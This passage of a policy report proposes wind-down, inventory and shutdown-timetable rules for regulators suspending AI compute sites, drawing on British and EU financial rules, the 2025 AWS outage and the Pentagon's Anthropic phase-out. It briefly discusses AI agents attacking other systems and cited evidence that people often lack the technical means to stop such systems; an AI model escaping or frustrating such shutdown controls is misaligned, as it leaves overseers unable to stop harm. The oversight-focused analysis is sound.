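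A threshold based on critical public services would have covered Daejeon and would cover the county cloud, but not the training campus. It also depends on operators knowing who their customers' customers are. Some operators might turn hospitals away to avoid having to file a plan.

| Threshold | Training campus, 200 MW, one developer | Public-sector cloud, 3 MW | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
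| Power, at 40 MW | Caught | Missed | Ignores what the machines do |
| Computing capacity | Caught | Missed | Needs regular revision as chips improve |
| Number of customers | Missed | Probably missed | A reseller can hide thousands of clients |
| Any critical public service | Missed | Caught | The operator may not know |

Some of these misses are harmless. If the county cloud has its own building and needs no AI license, the regulator can't suspend it, so it needs good backups more than a wind-down plan. The miss becomes dangerous when the same cloud rents one hall on a licensed 300 MW campus, so the threshold should apply to the whole licensed site, however small the tenant. The training campus needs a plan because it has model weights to protect, but the plan can be short because it has no customers to move.

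That suggests a filing duty with two levels. Every licensed facility would file a short set of facts. A facility that hosts outside customers would also file a full plan, and one that hosts any critical public service would have to test that plan live as well.

The regulator could also keep a power to name particular companies, as the British Treasury does. The EU has designated 19 technology firms under its own rules for suppliers to the financial sector, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Naming companies one by one avoids absurd results near a numerical limit, but it is slow. The British rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but applied to nobody for more than 18 months.

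### Who writes the plan

The operator could write the plan, as American banks do, or the regulator could write it from the operator's data, as EU regulators do for banks.

The case for the American approach is that the operator knows which breaker feeds which hall. The FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) similarly calls financial firms "best placed" to identify what would make their plans credible and operable. An operator's engineers may also find faults as they write the plan and, unlike an official in another city, they can fix them.

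However, an operator that would rather not move its customers may not mind a plan that makes the site look impossible to close.

A regulator has the advantage of seeing every plan. Suppose five operators each name the same cloud company as the receiving provider. Each plan might work alone, but all five would fail if the regulator suspended the sites together. The regulator is also better placed to decide whether benefit payments should come before a hospital's billing system. But it would need engineers that it probably doesn't have, and an operator could blame the regulator's plan for anything that went wrong.

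Dividing the work is probably the best arrangement. The operator would set out the facts and the shutdown steps, and the regulator would set priorities among public services and check whether plans conflict. Customers would write their own exit plans.

British financial regulation already includes two parts of this duty. The Bank of England expects critical suppliers to share their termination plans with customers, who can use them in their own planning. The PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, expects those firms to plan for a "stressed exit" from any important supplier, which means leaving in bad circumstances, such as the supplier's insolvency, when other measures have failed. The PRA's *SS2/21* sets no preferred method, so a firm can bring the work back in-house or move it to another supplier, as long as its important services continue. The PRA wants firms to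 start on the exit plan before they sign the contract, while they can still compare suppliers.

A bank has staff who can write an exit plan, but a county ambulance service may have only one person who looks after computers. The operator should probably have to give customers like the ambulance service a draft plan with the technical parts filled in.

The PRA also expects firms to settle in advance who signs off the plan and who decides to activate it. In a suspension, the regulator's order activates the plan, so the operator's plan should instead name someone who can tell an engineer to open a breaker at any hour without first calling the board.

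### A model table of contents

According to Linklaters' *FCA continues its focus on wind-down plans*, the FCA's online guidance describes four parts of a typical wind-down plan: the scenarios that could end the business, the steps for closing it, the money and other resources needed, and processes for dealing with obstacles. A compute plan would still need the kind of narrative that the FDIC wants to drop from bank plans. The duty should treat phone numbers differently from the shutdown sequence, because a number can go out of date within days while a sensible sequence may last for years.

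A simple rule would be that an entry is a fact if an inspector could check it today against the site, a contract or a telephone. Every fact would carry a date and the name of the person responsible for it. A model plan might look like this:

| Part | What it holds | Kind | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority and contacts | Who can stop each hall, their deputies, 24-hour numbers, a contact for each critical service | Fact | Monthly |
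| 2. Site diagrams | Power, cooling and network, with every point where engineers can cut off one hall alone | Fact | Within 7 days of a change |
| 3. Customers and services | What runs where, and who depends on it | Fact | Continuous |
| 4. Shared systems | Logins, storage and network controls that serve more than one customer | Fact | Within 7 days of a change |
| 5. Contracts | Leases, power, network, resellers and key suppliers, with their termination clauses | Fact | When signed or changed |
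| 6. Staff | The people needed during a suspension, and which company employs them | Fact | Monthly |
| 7. Scenarios | One tenant stopped at once; the whole site closed in a day; the whole site closed over 30 days | Narrative | Yearly |
| 8. Shutdown sequence | What stops first and why, with times measured in tests | Narrative, with facts | After each test |
| 9. Customer transition | Receiving providers, reserved capacity and help for customers | Both | Quarterly |
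| 10. Weights and data | How staff secure and preserve them; exact locations in a separate annex | Both | Quarterly |
| 11. Notices | Draft messages to customers, officials and the press | Narrative | Yearly |
| 12. Money | Cost of the suspension and where the cash is | Fact | Quarterly |
| 13. Reopening | The evidence the operator would offer, and the order in which services return | Narrative | Yearly |
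| 14. Test record | Every result, including failures, and faults still open | Fact | After each test |

Part 8 could also borrow the British requirement that a critical supplier set a "maximum tolerable level of disruption" for each important service and tell its customers what it is. The Bank of England wants at least one measure of that level to be a length of time. With a similar figure for each critical service, engineers would know which services can bear a ten-minute interruption during a move.

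Financial firms' wind-down plans also need triggers, the points at which the board must consider closing. The FCA found that many firms had set theirs vaguely or without justification, and warned that boards would then decide too late, with little money or time left. A compute operator has less need of triggers because the order to suspend comes from outside, but an early one could still help. For example, the plan could require the operator to check every contact and take fresh backups within 48 hours of the regulator opening a formal investigation.

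### Binding customers, resellers, landlords and suppliers

The license binds only the operator. If the landlord locks the building when the operator stops paying rent, or a reseller refuses to name its clients, the plan fails through no fault of the person who wrote it.

Some firms that the FCA reviewed relied on contracts held by their parent company. They planned to transfer those contracts to themselves once a wind-down had begun. The FCA judged this unlikely to work, because transferring a contract takes too much time and effort during a wind-down. The operator should therefore agree the necessary terms in advance. For compute they might include the following:

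- Customers would keep an emergency contact up to date, declare any critical public service they run, and take part in tests. They would also agree in advance which data the operator may hand to a receiving provider.
- Resellers would accept the same terms and impose them on their own clients. They would keep a client list that the operator can open on the day of an order.
- Landlords would let staff and receiving providers into the building throughout a suspension, and would not seize servers over unpaid rent without notice to the regulator.
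- Suppliers of power, cooling, network links and specialist staff would keep working as long as somebody pays them. They could not end the contract merely because the regulator had issued an order.

The contract term for resellers has a precedent in British banking. The PRA expects a bank to let an important supplier subcontract work only if the subcontractor grants the same rights of access, audit and information as the supplier did. A similar clause would let a compute regulator trace service from the operator through a reseller to a hospital.

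Contracts can't solve every problem. Some insurers' contingency plans include step-in rights, which allow a customer to take over a failed supplier's operation. In a 2019 review, the PRA praised insurers that recognized how hard these rights are to use when the supplier's services are shared. Twelve hospitals, for example, can't all step in and run one storage system. Encryption also limits what contracts can do. If a customer alone holds the keys, the Bank of England doesn't require the supplier to decrypt the data before returning it, so a hospital that has lost its keys will get back 40 terabytes of data it can't read.

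The other difficulty is bargaining power. An ambulance service can't negotiate terms with a large cloud company, and a small operator may be just as unable to negotiate with its utility. The law could instead set the terms and make them part of every contract at a licensed site, including contracts signed before the law passed. That is a heavy intervention, and suppliers would probably charge more because of it.

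### Updates, secrecy and bad plans

In 2022, the FCA reviewed ten insurance brokers and found that some had not updated their wind-down plans for some time (*Assessing liquidity for orderly wind-down*, 2022). It recommended that firms review their plans every year or after a major change in the business.

Updating the plan once a year is not enough for a data center, which may gain a hall and lose a reseller in the same month. The duty could list the changes that require an update within, say, 14 days. These could include a new critical public service, a new login or storage system that several customers share, a change of landlord, and a tenant that takes more than a tenth of the site's power.

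A good plan would help a saboteur, since it shows which switch cuts off ambulance services and where the model weights are. The simplest protection is to divide the plan among its readers. The public might see the scenarios and test results, and each customer would see the parts that affect its own service. The regulator would hold everything except the exact locations of weights and keys, which could stay in an annex that inspectors read on site.

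Secrecy can also obstruct inspection. During a fire safety check at the Daejeon center the year before it burned, inspectors could not examine the server rooms on the second to fifth floors because they were a secure area, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection*. Entry required the facility manager's approval. It isn't clear that an inspection would have prevented the fire, but a compute regulator should clear its inspectors in advance, and the operator should not be able to keep them out.

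If a plan is poor, the regulator's first step is to order the operator to fix it. The FCA can do this with financial firms. South Korea can issue corrective orders or fines when a company carries out its disaster plan badly, according to w.media's *Data centers in Korea Subject To New Disaster Management*. British regulators can also require a review by an outside expert. Teneo's *Solvent wind down plans and the regulatory agenda* notes that they have done so over wind-down plans, and that the FCA has threatened to stop firms from carrying on regulated business.

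Threatening suspension would work badly for compute, because the operators with poor plans are the ones whose customers would suffer most if the regulator suspended them. A bar on expansion is better, and American regulators used a version of it against Wells Fargo in 2016. It would immediately affect an operator that wants to add 100 MW next year, but it might not matter to one whose campus is full. In that case, the regulator could forbid new critical services, which would at least stop the problem from growing, and fine the operator for each day of delay.

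Regulators probably have the most leverage before a site opens. Linklaters points out that British payment firms must submit a wind-down plan when they apply for authorization. A compute operator under the same rule would have a strong reason to install separate switches for each hall during construction, when doing so is cheapest.

### Three tests, each with a pass mark

FCA reviewers called testing the best way to show that a plan works. Certificates are a poor substitute because, as the Bank of England warns, an audit may confirm that a recovery policy exists without showing how well it would work in a particular emergency.

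A desk exercise is the cheapest test. The regulator gives the duty team a mock order at 5 p.m. on the Friday before a public holiday. At the example site, the order might require the team to stop the AI developer's 200 MW within an hour and keep the general cloud running. Twenty minutes in, the regulator adds a complication, such as a half-finished network upgrade or a false rumor that patient records have leaked. The Bank of England suggests similar ways to make a scenario harder and requires critical suppliers to run scenario tests at least once a year.

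To pass, the team would have to identify the right breakers and switches, list every critical service that shares equipment with the developer, and reach a person at each of those services, all within 60 minutes. The team would fail if it missed even one critical service. An obvious weakness of the exercise is that everyone in the room may believe a switch works when it doesn't.

Moving real customers in a live test would reveal the broken switch. Critical suppliers in Britain must already rehearse their incident response with a representative sample of customers within a year of designation, and at least every two years after that. They may make the rehearsal a pass-or-fail test. But the rehearsal doesn't require anyone to move anything, so a compute regulator would need to go further. It could pick 20 customers at random and require the operator to run a working copy of each one's workload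 at the receiving provider for 24 hours.

The PRA expects firms to define a successful exit by measurable criteria such as cost, time and whether the service still works. A move might count as successful if the copy is running within the promised transition period, users can log in, and no data are missing.

Requiring all 20 test moves to succeed is a reasonable pass mark for ordinary customers. If they do, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the site's customers would fail to move. If the regulator also passes an operator that manages 18 out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the regulator would need to see 59 moves without a failure. Sampling isn't good enough for critical public services such as ambulance dispatch, so the operator should test every one of them, using a copy so that no real emergency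 call depends on the result.

The PRA warns that a test can itself create risks such as data theft, so the receiving provider should delete its copies afterwards. The Bank of England says suppliers' exercises need a critical mass of participants to be effective, but British financial firms don't have to join them, so the customer contract should require them to take part. A live test that moves 20 customers on a quiet weekend is also weak evidence that the receiving provider has room for all customers at once.

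An unannounced data request checks the factual half of the plan. A PRA rule already requires banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to ensure that important suppliers admit the PRA's representatives during business hours, "with or without notice". A compute operator should get no warning and perhaps four hours to respond, since Anthropic took less than five to carry out the June 2026 order. The FDIC's proposed test would give a bank advance warning and 48 hours.

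The regulator might ask for the diagram of one hall, the customers on one cluster, the landlord's contract and the time of the last backup for each critical service. An inspector would then check ten randomly chosen racks against the list while a colleague called 20 of the emergency numbers. The operator would pass only if it delivered every document on time, all ten racks matched, and at least 19 people answered within 15 minutes.

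The Bank of England gives suppliers up to six months after an exercise to report on the changes they have made to their response plans. Six months may be reasonable for fixing a badly worded notice, but an operator that finds it can't cut off one hall without also cutting off the next should have to report that the same day.

### Signs of a plan that exists only on paper

The British record suggests that most first wind-down plans will be poor. The FCA's 2022 review of firms in several markets, including some of the largest, found that most plans were at an early stage and many had substantial gaps. Three years later, the FCA looked at 14 payment and e-money firms. None had fully followed its guidance on financial resources, and almost all the wind-down plans needed more work, according to Freshfields' *E-money and payment firms face FCA scrutiny over risk management*. The first compute operators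 will not have the regulator, published guidance and repeated warnings that these firms had.

The FCA distinguishes between wind-down planning, which means working out the risks and the resources needed, and the plan as a document. It considers a lack of planning the more serious fault. An inspector could look for these signs that an operator has the document without the planning:

- The only edits each year come in the week before the filing deadline.
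- People named in the plan have left, or have never read it.
- An essential step begins after the order arrives with "negotiate" or "transfer the contract".
- Every duration is a round number, and nobody can say who measured it.
- The plan relies on help from a parent company that the same order might affect.
- The only copy is on the servers that the operator would switch off.
- No test has ever found a fault. The Bank of England tells suppliers to avoid an "excessive 'good news culture'" when they assess themselves.
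- The plan lists backups but gives no date on which anyone restored a service from one.

More than 60% of the systems at the Daejeon center were said to be backed up daily. Yet Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 systems destroyed by the fire had disaster recovery, so there was no second set of machines ready to take over. An inspector who had asked to see one of those systems running elsewhere would have quickly discovered this.

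## Listing what runs on the site and who depends on it

A wind-down plan needs an inventory of what runs on the site and what each workload depends on. The operator's billing system is a poor source for this, because a hospital with records stored on the site, for example, may pay another company instead of the operator. No law seems to prescribe how a compute facility should make such an inventory, so the method here is a proposal.

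### Building the inventory

Direct customers are the easiest to list first because the operator already has their contracts. Engineers match each account to its racks, and each rack to a power meter. If the meters at the 300 MW example site add up to 300 MW but the racks matched to accounts draw only 297 MW, someone unlisted is using the other 3 MW, enough for 1,500 GPUs at 2 kW each.

The operator then asks each reseller for the same details about its clients and repeats the request down the chain until it reaches the organization that uses the service. An ambulance service might buy dispatch software from a specialist company, which rents servers from a reseller, which rents them from the operator.

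For stored data, the inventory should record the volume, how quickly the data change, when they were last copied elsewhere, and who holds the encryption keys. It should also record any legal limits on where the data may go, because these could rule out a receiving provider in another country.

Shared services are easy to miss because customers don't usually rent them by name. They include the login system, the store of encryption keys, and the name servers that turn service names into network addresses. The operator should record what each workload needs to start as well as what it needs to keep running. A dispatch program might run for months without contacting the login system, then fail to restart because the login system is off.

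Outside systems also call the site. A pharmacy in another city may look up hospital records 200 times a day without being a customer of anyone on the campus. Network logs record the addresses and frequency of such calls, but a week of logs isn't enough because a benefits agency may pay people only once a month. The logs should cover at least one full payment cycle, and the operator should ask about jobs that run yearly.

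Engineers can check the result by starting a copy of the dispatch system on an isolated network, cutting one connection at a time, and noting what breaks.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Written records are likely to miss some dependencies, even at a company that knows its systems very well. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a long outage in October 2025 that began with one database service, DynamoDB, in Northern Virginia (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

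Several copies of a program keep the database's network addresses up to date. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, one copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

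Customers could reach the database again in just under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than fourteen. Amazon's system for starting new servers used the same database to track its physical machines, so customers couldn't start new servers, though those already running stayed healthy. When the database came back, the system tried to register so many machines that its attempts timed out and piled up. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and server launches didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m. on October 20.

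For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used Amazon's standard login credentials couldn't run queries in Redshift, a data analysis service, because Redshift was looking up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Amazon calls this a defect, so a customer in Frankfurt could hardly have known to include this dependency in an inventory.

Customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours either. The support center had moved to another region, as Amazon had designed it to, but a system that supplies account details returned invalid responses and locked out legitimate users. A suspended operator would hear from all its customers at once, so it needs a way to talk to them that doesn't depend on their accounts.

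The outage also affected people who may never have heard of DynamoDB. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-center service got busy tones or dead air, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage started a debate among Amazon's users about redundancy, spreading systems over several regions, and leaving the public cloud. Spreading did help customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions, because they could still use those copies.

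Amazon's account gives times but not numbers of customers, and it doesn't cover what customers knew beforehand. The claim that many of the links surprised customers is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one for the Redshift defect. A suspension would be harsher than this outage because it would stop servers already running. An operator that plans to restart dispatch at a second site should check in advance whether that site can start a server and let someone log in while the first site is completely off.

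### What the operator can't see

An operator can count the machines a workload uses, meter their power, and see which addresses they exchange traffic with, all without knowing what the workload is. If a hospital holds its own encryption keys, for example, the operator can't tell its records from any other encrypted data. The operator only needs a label that gives the type of service, how long the service can be down, and whom to call. It therefore has no need to demand the hospital's keys, which would defeat the point of encryption.

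A reseller may appear as a single account with 3,000 servers. It has good reason to keep its client list private, because the operator could use the list to sell to those clients directly. As a compromise, the reseller could give the operator an anonymous entry for each client, with the client's machines, its tolerance for downtime and a 24-hour contact number that the reseller forwards. The regulator could hold the clients' names.

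When a customer hasn't said what a workload is for, it is often because nobody asked. Traffic is a weak clue, since ambulance dispatch and online games are both busy at 4 a.m. The purpose can also change without a new contract, for example when a test database goes live.

Customers may not know what they depend on. Shelby (2026) writes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms' records of their AI dependencies are often incomplete. The AI may come inside a purchased product, or a team may build it into a workflow without telling whoever keeps the records. For example, if a hospital's software vendor has added an AI transcription tool that runs at the facility and hasn't announced it, the tool may be missing from both the hospital's records and the operator's.

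### Three ways to find the critical workloads

Someone has to tell the operator which workloads are critical. The customer could declare them, public bodies could register the services they depend on, or the regulator could designate critical services itself.

Asking customers whether their services are critical takes little time or money, and an ambulance service probably knows better than anyone how long it can manage without its software. But if customers who declare themselves critical get a longer transition period for free, online shops will declare themselves critical too. If they have to pay a surcharge, an ambulance service with a tight budget may not declare itself critical. It might work to charge nothing but require anyone who makes a declaration to join the yearly live test, which many shops would find too much trouble.

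A register kept by public bodies would start with each service and trace it to the site. A county would list ambulance dispatch and the company that supplies the software, then ask that company which site it runs on. The county gains nothing from this work unless a suspension happens, and honestly recording that a service has no backup can be embarrassing because it may lead to questions about the budget. Vendors may refuse to name their suppliers. The register would also miss private services that the public relies on, such as a pharmacy chain.

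If the regulator designates critical services, it can see patterns across sites, such as three counties whose dispatch systems all run on the same campus. But officials would take the blame for leaving a service out, and rarely for adding one too many, so the list would tend to grow. Operators might also lobby to get their own tenants on the list, as protection against suspension.

Combining the three is probably best. Public bodies would register their services, customers would declare how long an outage they can tolerate, and the operator would match both against its inventory. The regulator would settle disagreements and designate any service that had been missed. For the matching to work, each service would need a reference number that appears in every contract in the chain.

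### Europe's register of technology contracts

European finance already has a register of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, firms must mark which contracts support a "critical or important" function, tell their supervisor when a function becomes critical, and hand over the register on request. Supervisors combine the registers their firms compile to find suppliers that many of them share.

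For critical functions, DORA also requires a firm to have an exit strategy that lets it leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The firm needs a documented and tested plan that identifies alternatives and sets out how to move its data securely. The contract must include a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves. A suspension order could forbid the supplier from doing so, and a private contract presumably couldn't override the order, so a compute law would have to require a transition period in the order itself.

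Firms found the registers hard to fill in. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Of the rest, half failed fewer than five of the 116 checks and half failed five or more. EU supervisors said the quality was in line with their expectations. Financial firms have compliance departments and long experience of supervision, so a county's first attempt would probably be worse. A register could also pass every check and still leave out a supplier that nobody at the firm knew about.

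Authorities collected the first full set of registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. They used them to decide which suppliers the EU should oversee directly. DORA sets four criteria:

- how much damage a large failure of the supplier would do to financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- whether those firms need it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors;
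- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data and workloads.

Suppliers then had a chance to object, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 designations followed on November 18. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes they include data center providers as well as large cloud companies. They include no AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said such companies would probably qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One official said AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, which suggests the label may have some commercial value.

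Britain is also keeping its list of critical third parties short. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury designated a second group of five on November 17, bringing the total to nine, and that the government expects the number to remain small.

A compute regulator would need to change at least two features of the EU system. The registers are yearly snapshots as of December 31 of the previous year, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*. If a hospital moved onto the campus in January, officials who relied on the snapshot might not find out for more than a year. DORA also only requires contracts to state the region or country where the supplier provides the service and keeps the data, but a regulator about to suspend one campus would need to know which contracts depend on that campus.

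DORA's overseers have more power to investigate suppliers than to change how they operate. They can inspect suppliers and demand documents. If a supplier refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The fines stop after six months, so they total less than two days' turnover. Overseers can only make recommendations about how a supplier runs its services, and they need the supplier's consent to inspect a site outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers. A compute regulator that issued licenses would be in a stronger position, because it could make a complete inventory a condition of the license.

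It is too early to say whether the registers have made European finance more resilient. Firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents*, 2026). Dependence on outside suppliers caused nearly a third of them (Pillsbury, 2026). ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* states that the direct effect on clients was generally limited. There is no earlier year to compare these figures with, and they don't show whether firms with better registers recovered faster.

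### Fallbacks that nobody has practiced

Shelby, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes a way for British financial firms to work out what would happen if a contract for AI they use suddenly ended, which a list of contracts doesn't show. A firm would list the AI behind each important service and sort it into tiers. It would then decide how wrong the AI's answers can get before the service counts as failed, because a model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse. After that, it would build and rehearse fallbacks and look for suppliers that several services share.

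The tiers depend on how critical the AI is and how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby calls an AI component "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as staff doing the work by hand, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

| Shelby's tier | What is in it | What the firm should do |
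|---|---|---|
| Most serious | Critical, with no fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit, and redesign the service so that the AI is replaceable |
| Second | Critical, with a fallback or a substitute | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| Third | Not critical, with no fallback | Make sure critical services don't start to rely on it |
| Least serious | Not critical, and easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring |

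Shelby mainly argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Staff can take over from an AI system only if the firm still employs enough of them, they still know how to do the work, and they practice. Shelby gives the example of a customer-service chatbot backed by a staffed call center. This is safe enough until the firm cuts the call center to save money, leaving the documented fallback without the staff to carry it out.

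The framework is a proposal with invented examples, and Shelby admits that the sorting depends on judgment rather than measurement. But the point about fallbacks applies beyond AI. Two hospitals may both say they can manage for a day on paper charts. If one practices every three months and the other has nurses who have never used a paper chart, they belong in different tiers. The operator should ask each critical customer when it last ran on its fallback, and for how long. If it never has, the operator should sort the service as if it had no fallback.

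Shelby also warns that a supplier can matter a great deal even if no single use of it is critical, because everything that relies on it fails at the same time. The same is true of a campus that holds the records of a hundred small clinics. Each clinic may be able to send patients elsewhere for a day, but not if all the other clinics nearby have lost their records too.

### The example site in four tiers

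For a suspension, the most useful way to sort workloads is by how long each can be down before the outage causes serious harm. The table does this for the example site, using assumed amounts of power and data for each tier.

| Tier | Can be down for | Workloads | Power | Cloud customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Ambulance dispatch, live hospital records, and the login, key and network systems they need | 2 MW | 1 petabyte |
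| 2 | A day | Benefit payments, payroll, online shops, and 15,000 rented GPUs that answer live requests | 40 MW | 14 petabytes |
| 3 | A month | 25,000 rented GPUs used for research, company archives, and the AI developer's public models, which it can also run at another site | 105 MW | 25 petabytes |
| 4 | Indefinitely | The AI developer's training runs, test systems and spare copies of data | 153 MW | 20 petabytes |

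Tier 1 uses less than 1% of the site's power, so keeping it running mainly requires separate power, cooling and network connections. A shared service belongs in the same tier as the most urgent workload that depends on it. If ambulance dispatch and 10,000 test servers use the same login system, that system belongs in Tier 1.

The tiers measure the harm from stopping a workload, but not the danger of letting it run. They therefore can't settle the order of shutdown alone, because a regulator may need to immediately stop a workload that is attacking other companies, whatever its tier. Tier 4 also doesn't permit the operator to delete anything, because a training run can wait indefinitely only if its last checkpoint survives.

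Some workloads belong in different tiers on different dates. Benefit payments can usually wait a day, but not once a payment run has started, so the inventory should list the dates of payment runs.

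## The shutdown timetable, from the order to reopening

A suspension order has to set a stop time for each workload, and the regulator may have to write the order before anyone fully understands what went wrong.

A shutdown order can take roughly three forms. An immediate stop takes effect within minutes or hours. A staged suspension gives each group of customers its own deadline, spread over perhaps 90 days. Long notice lets the whole site run until a single shutdown date six months or more away. No law appears to define these categories for compute, so both the categories and the rules below for choosing among them are proposals.

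### Choosing the order

The choice should depend mainly on whether the danger is continuing. Agents that are breaking into other companies' systems do more harm every hour. A training run that the operator hid from the regulator but that ended in March does not, although someone may be using the resulting model.

If the danger is continuing, the regulator needs to know whether engineers can isolate it to one customer or cluster. Often they may not be able to. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. In incidents involving AI agents where a stop was possible but didn't happen, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system rather than the legal authority. Machine classification of public reports is rough evidence, but it suggests that a regulator with full legal power might still have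 no technical means of stopping a system.

The regulator also has to consider whether a delay would let the operator hide evidence, since an administrator can delete a month of logs in seconds. That risk is a good reason for inspectors to arrive unannounced. Once there, they can copy the logs and block deletions while every service keeps running, so the risk rarely justifies turning off a service such as a hospital's records.

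| Danger continuing? | Can engineers isolate it? | Could delay hide evidence? | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Immediate stop for that customer or cluster, and a staged suspension for the rest if they have to stop at all |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Immediate stop for the whole site, except critical services on equipment that inspectors can show is separate |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Immediate freeze on records, then a staged suspension |
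| No | Yes or no | No | Long notice |

A regulator that doesn't yet know the answers should probably start with the narrowest immediate stop that would end the harm, because a broader one could interrupt ambulance dispatch overnight and cause harm that can't be undone. The regulator can widen the order the next morning.

### How much time governments have given

Governments have set transition periods for several other kinds of technology suppliers. US phone companies need permission even to end a service voluntarily. Under the rules in force in 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could let a domestic carrier end a service 31 days after accepting its application, or 60 days if the carrier dominated its market. International carriers had to give customers 30 days' notice.

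The FCC used similar periods when it expelled Chinese carriers. In an order released on November 2, 2021, it revoked the authority of China Telecom (Americas), the US arm of a Chinese state-owned company, on national security grounds. The company had 60 days to end its services and had to give customers at least 30 days' notice. It had asked for at least 18 months, arguing that many of its mobile customers had chosen it for its Chinese-language support and would struggle to replace it. The FCC replied that these customers had many cheap alternatives, some with the same support, and promised a guide to other options in English and Chinese. On December 30 the FCC's chairwoman, Rosenworcel (2021), wrote to the company's lawyer to hold the company to its January 3 deadline.

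China Unicom Americas got the same 60 days in early 2022. Dunn (2022), in *What the FCC's decision on China Unicom Americas means for data centers*, reports that the company could still sell data center services in the United States because the order covered only telecommunications. An FCC commissioner suggested examining whether the agency needed broader powers.

The Commerce Department was more generous to users of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred new sales from July 20, 2024, and software updates from September 29. According to International Trade Insights, the department announced the ban on June 20, 30 days before the first deadline and 101 days before the second. It let updates continue until then even though it believed that Russia could use the software to spy on Americans or plant malware.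 The bureau said it wanted to minimize disruption and give customers time to find alternatives. Cutting off updates immediately would also have left those customers vulnerable to other hackers.

Kaspersky said it would begin closing its US business on July 20, ten weeks before the deadline for stopping updates. A compute operator might also start losing interest and staff well before its customers have left.

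The longest period is also the only one that involves AI. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 5. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 6 memo that gave commanders 180 days, until September 2, to remove the technology. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using it in their Pentagon work. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

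The Pentagon missed the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes senior official Emil Michael's September 10 estimate that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. Michael added that Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence, had switched months earlier. In early October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) reports that people told the BBC that Claude had been in active use the week before. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which also carries the BBC's reporting, says the department had used Claude through Maven and had to move to other models.

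Some of the delay may have come from uncertainty about whether the ban would survive in court. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a parallel case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A compute order should state whether its deadlines keep running while the operator challenges it in court, because customers won't pay for a move that a judge might make unnecessary.

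| Government action | Date | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for carriers that choose to end a service | As of 2021 | 31 or 60 days after the FCC accepts a domestic application; 30 days' notice for international service | Routine procedure |
| China Telecom loses its authority | November 2, 2021 | 60 days, with 30 days' notice to customers | FCC refused 18 months and held to January 3, 2022 |
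| China Unicom loses its authority | Early 2022 | 60 days | Data center services stayed legal |
| Kaspersky ban | June 20, 2024 | 30 days for new sales, 101 days for updates | Company planned to start leaving after 30 days |
| Anthropic phase-out at the Pentagon | March 6, 2026 | 180 days | About 90% of classified work moved after 188 days; finished about a month late |

All of these were meant to be permanent, and none involved switching off a building. In the phone cases, the customer could find another carrier in an afternoon. The Pentagon had rival models available and a far larger budget than any county, but it still needed about seven months to replace one supplier. Moving a hospital's record system is probably harder than changing the model behind a program. A 90-day suspension therefore looks too short for customers unless they have arranged and tested a receiving provider in advance.

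### What to turn off first

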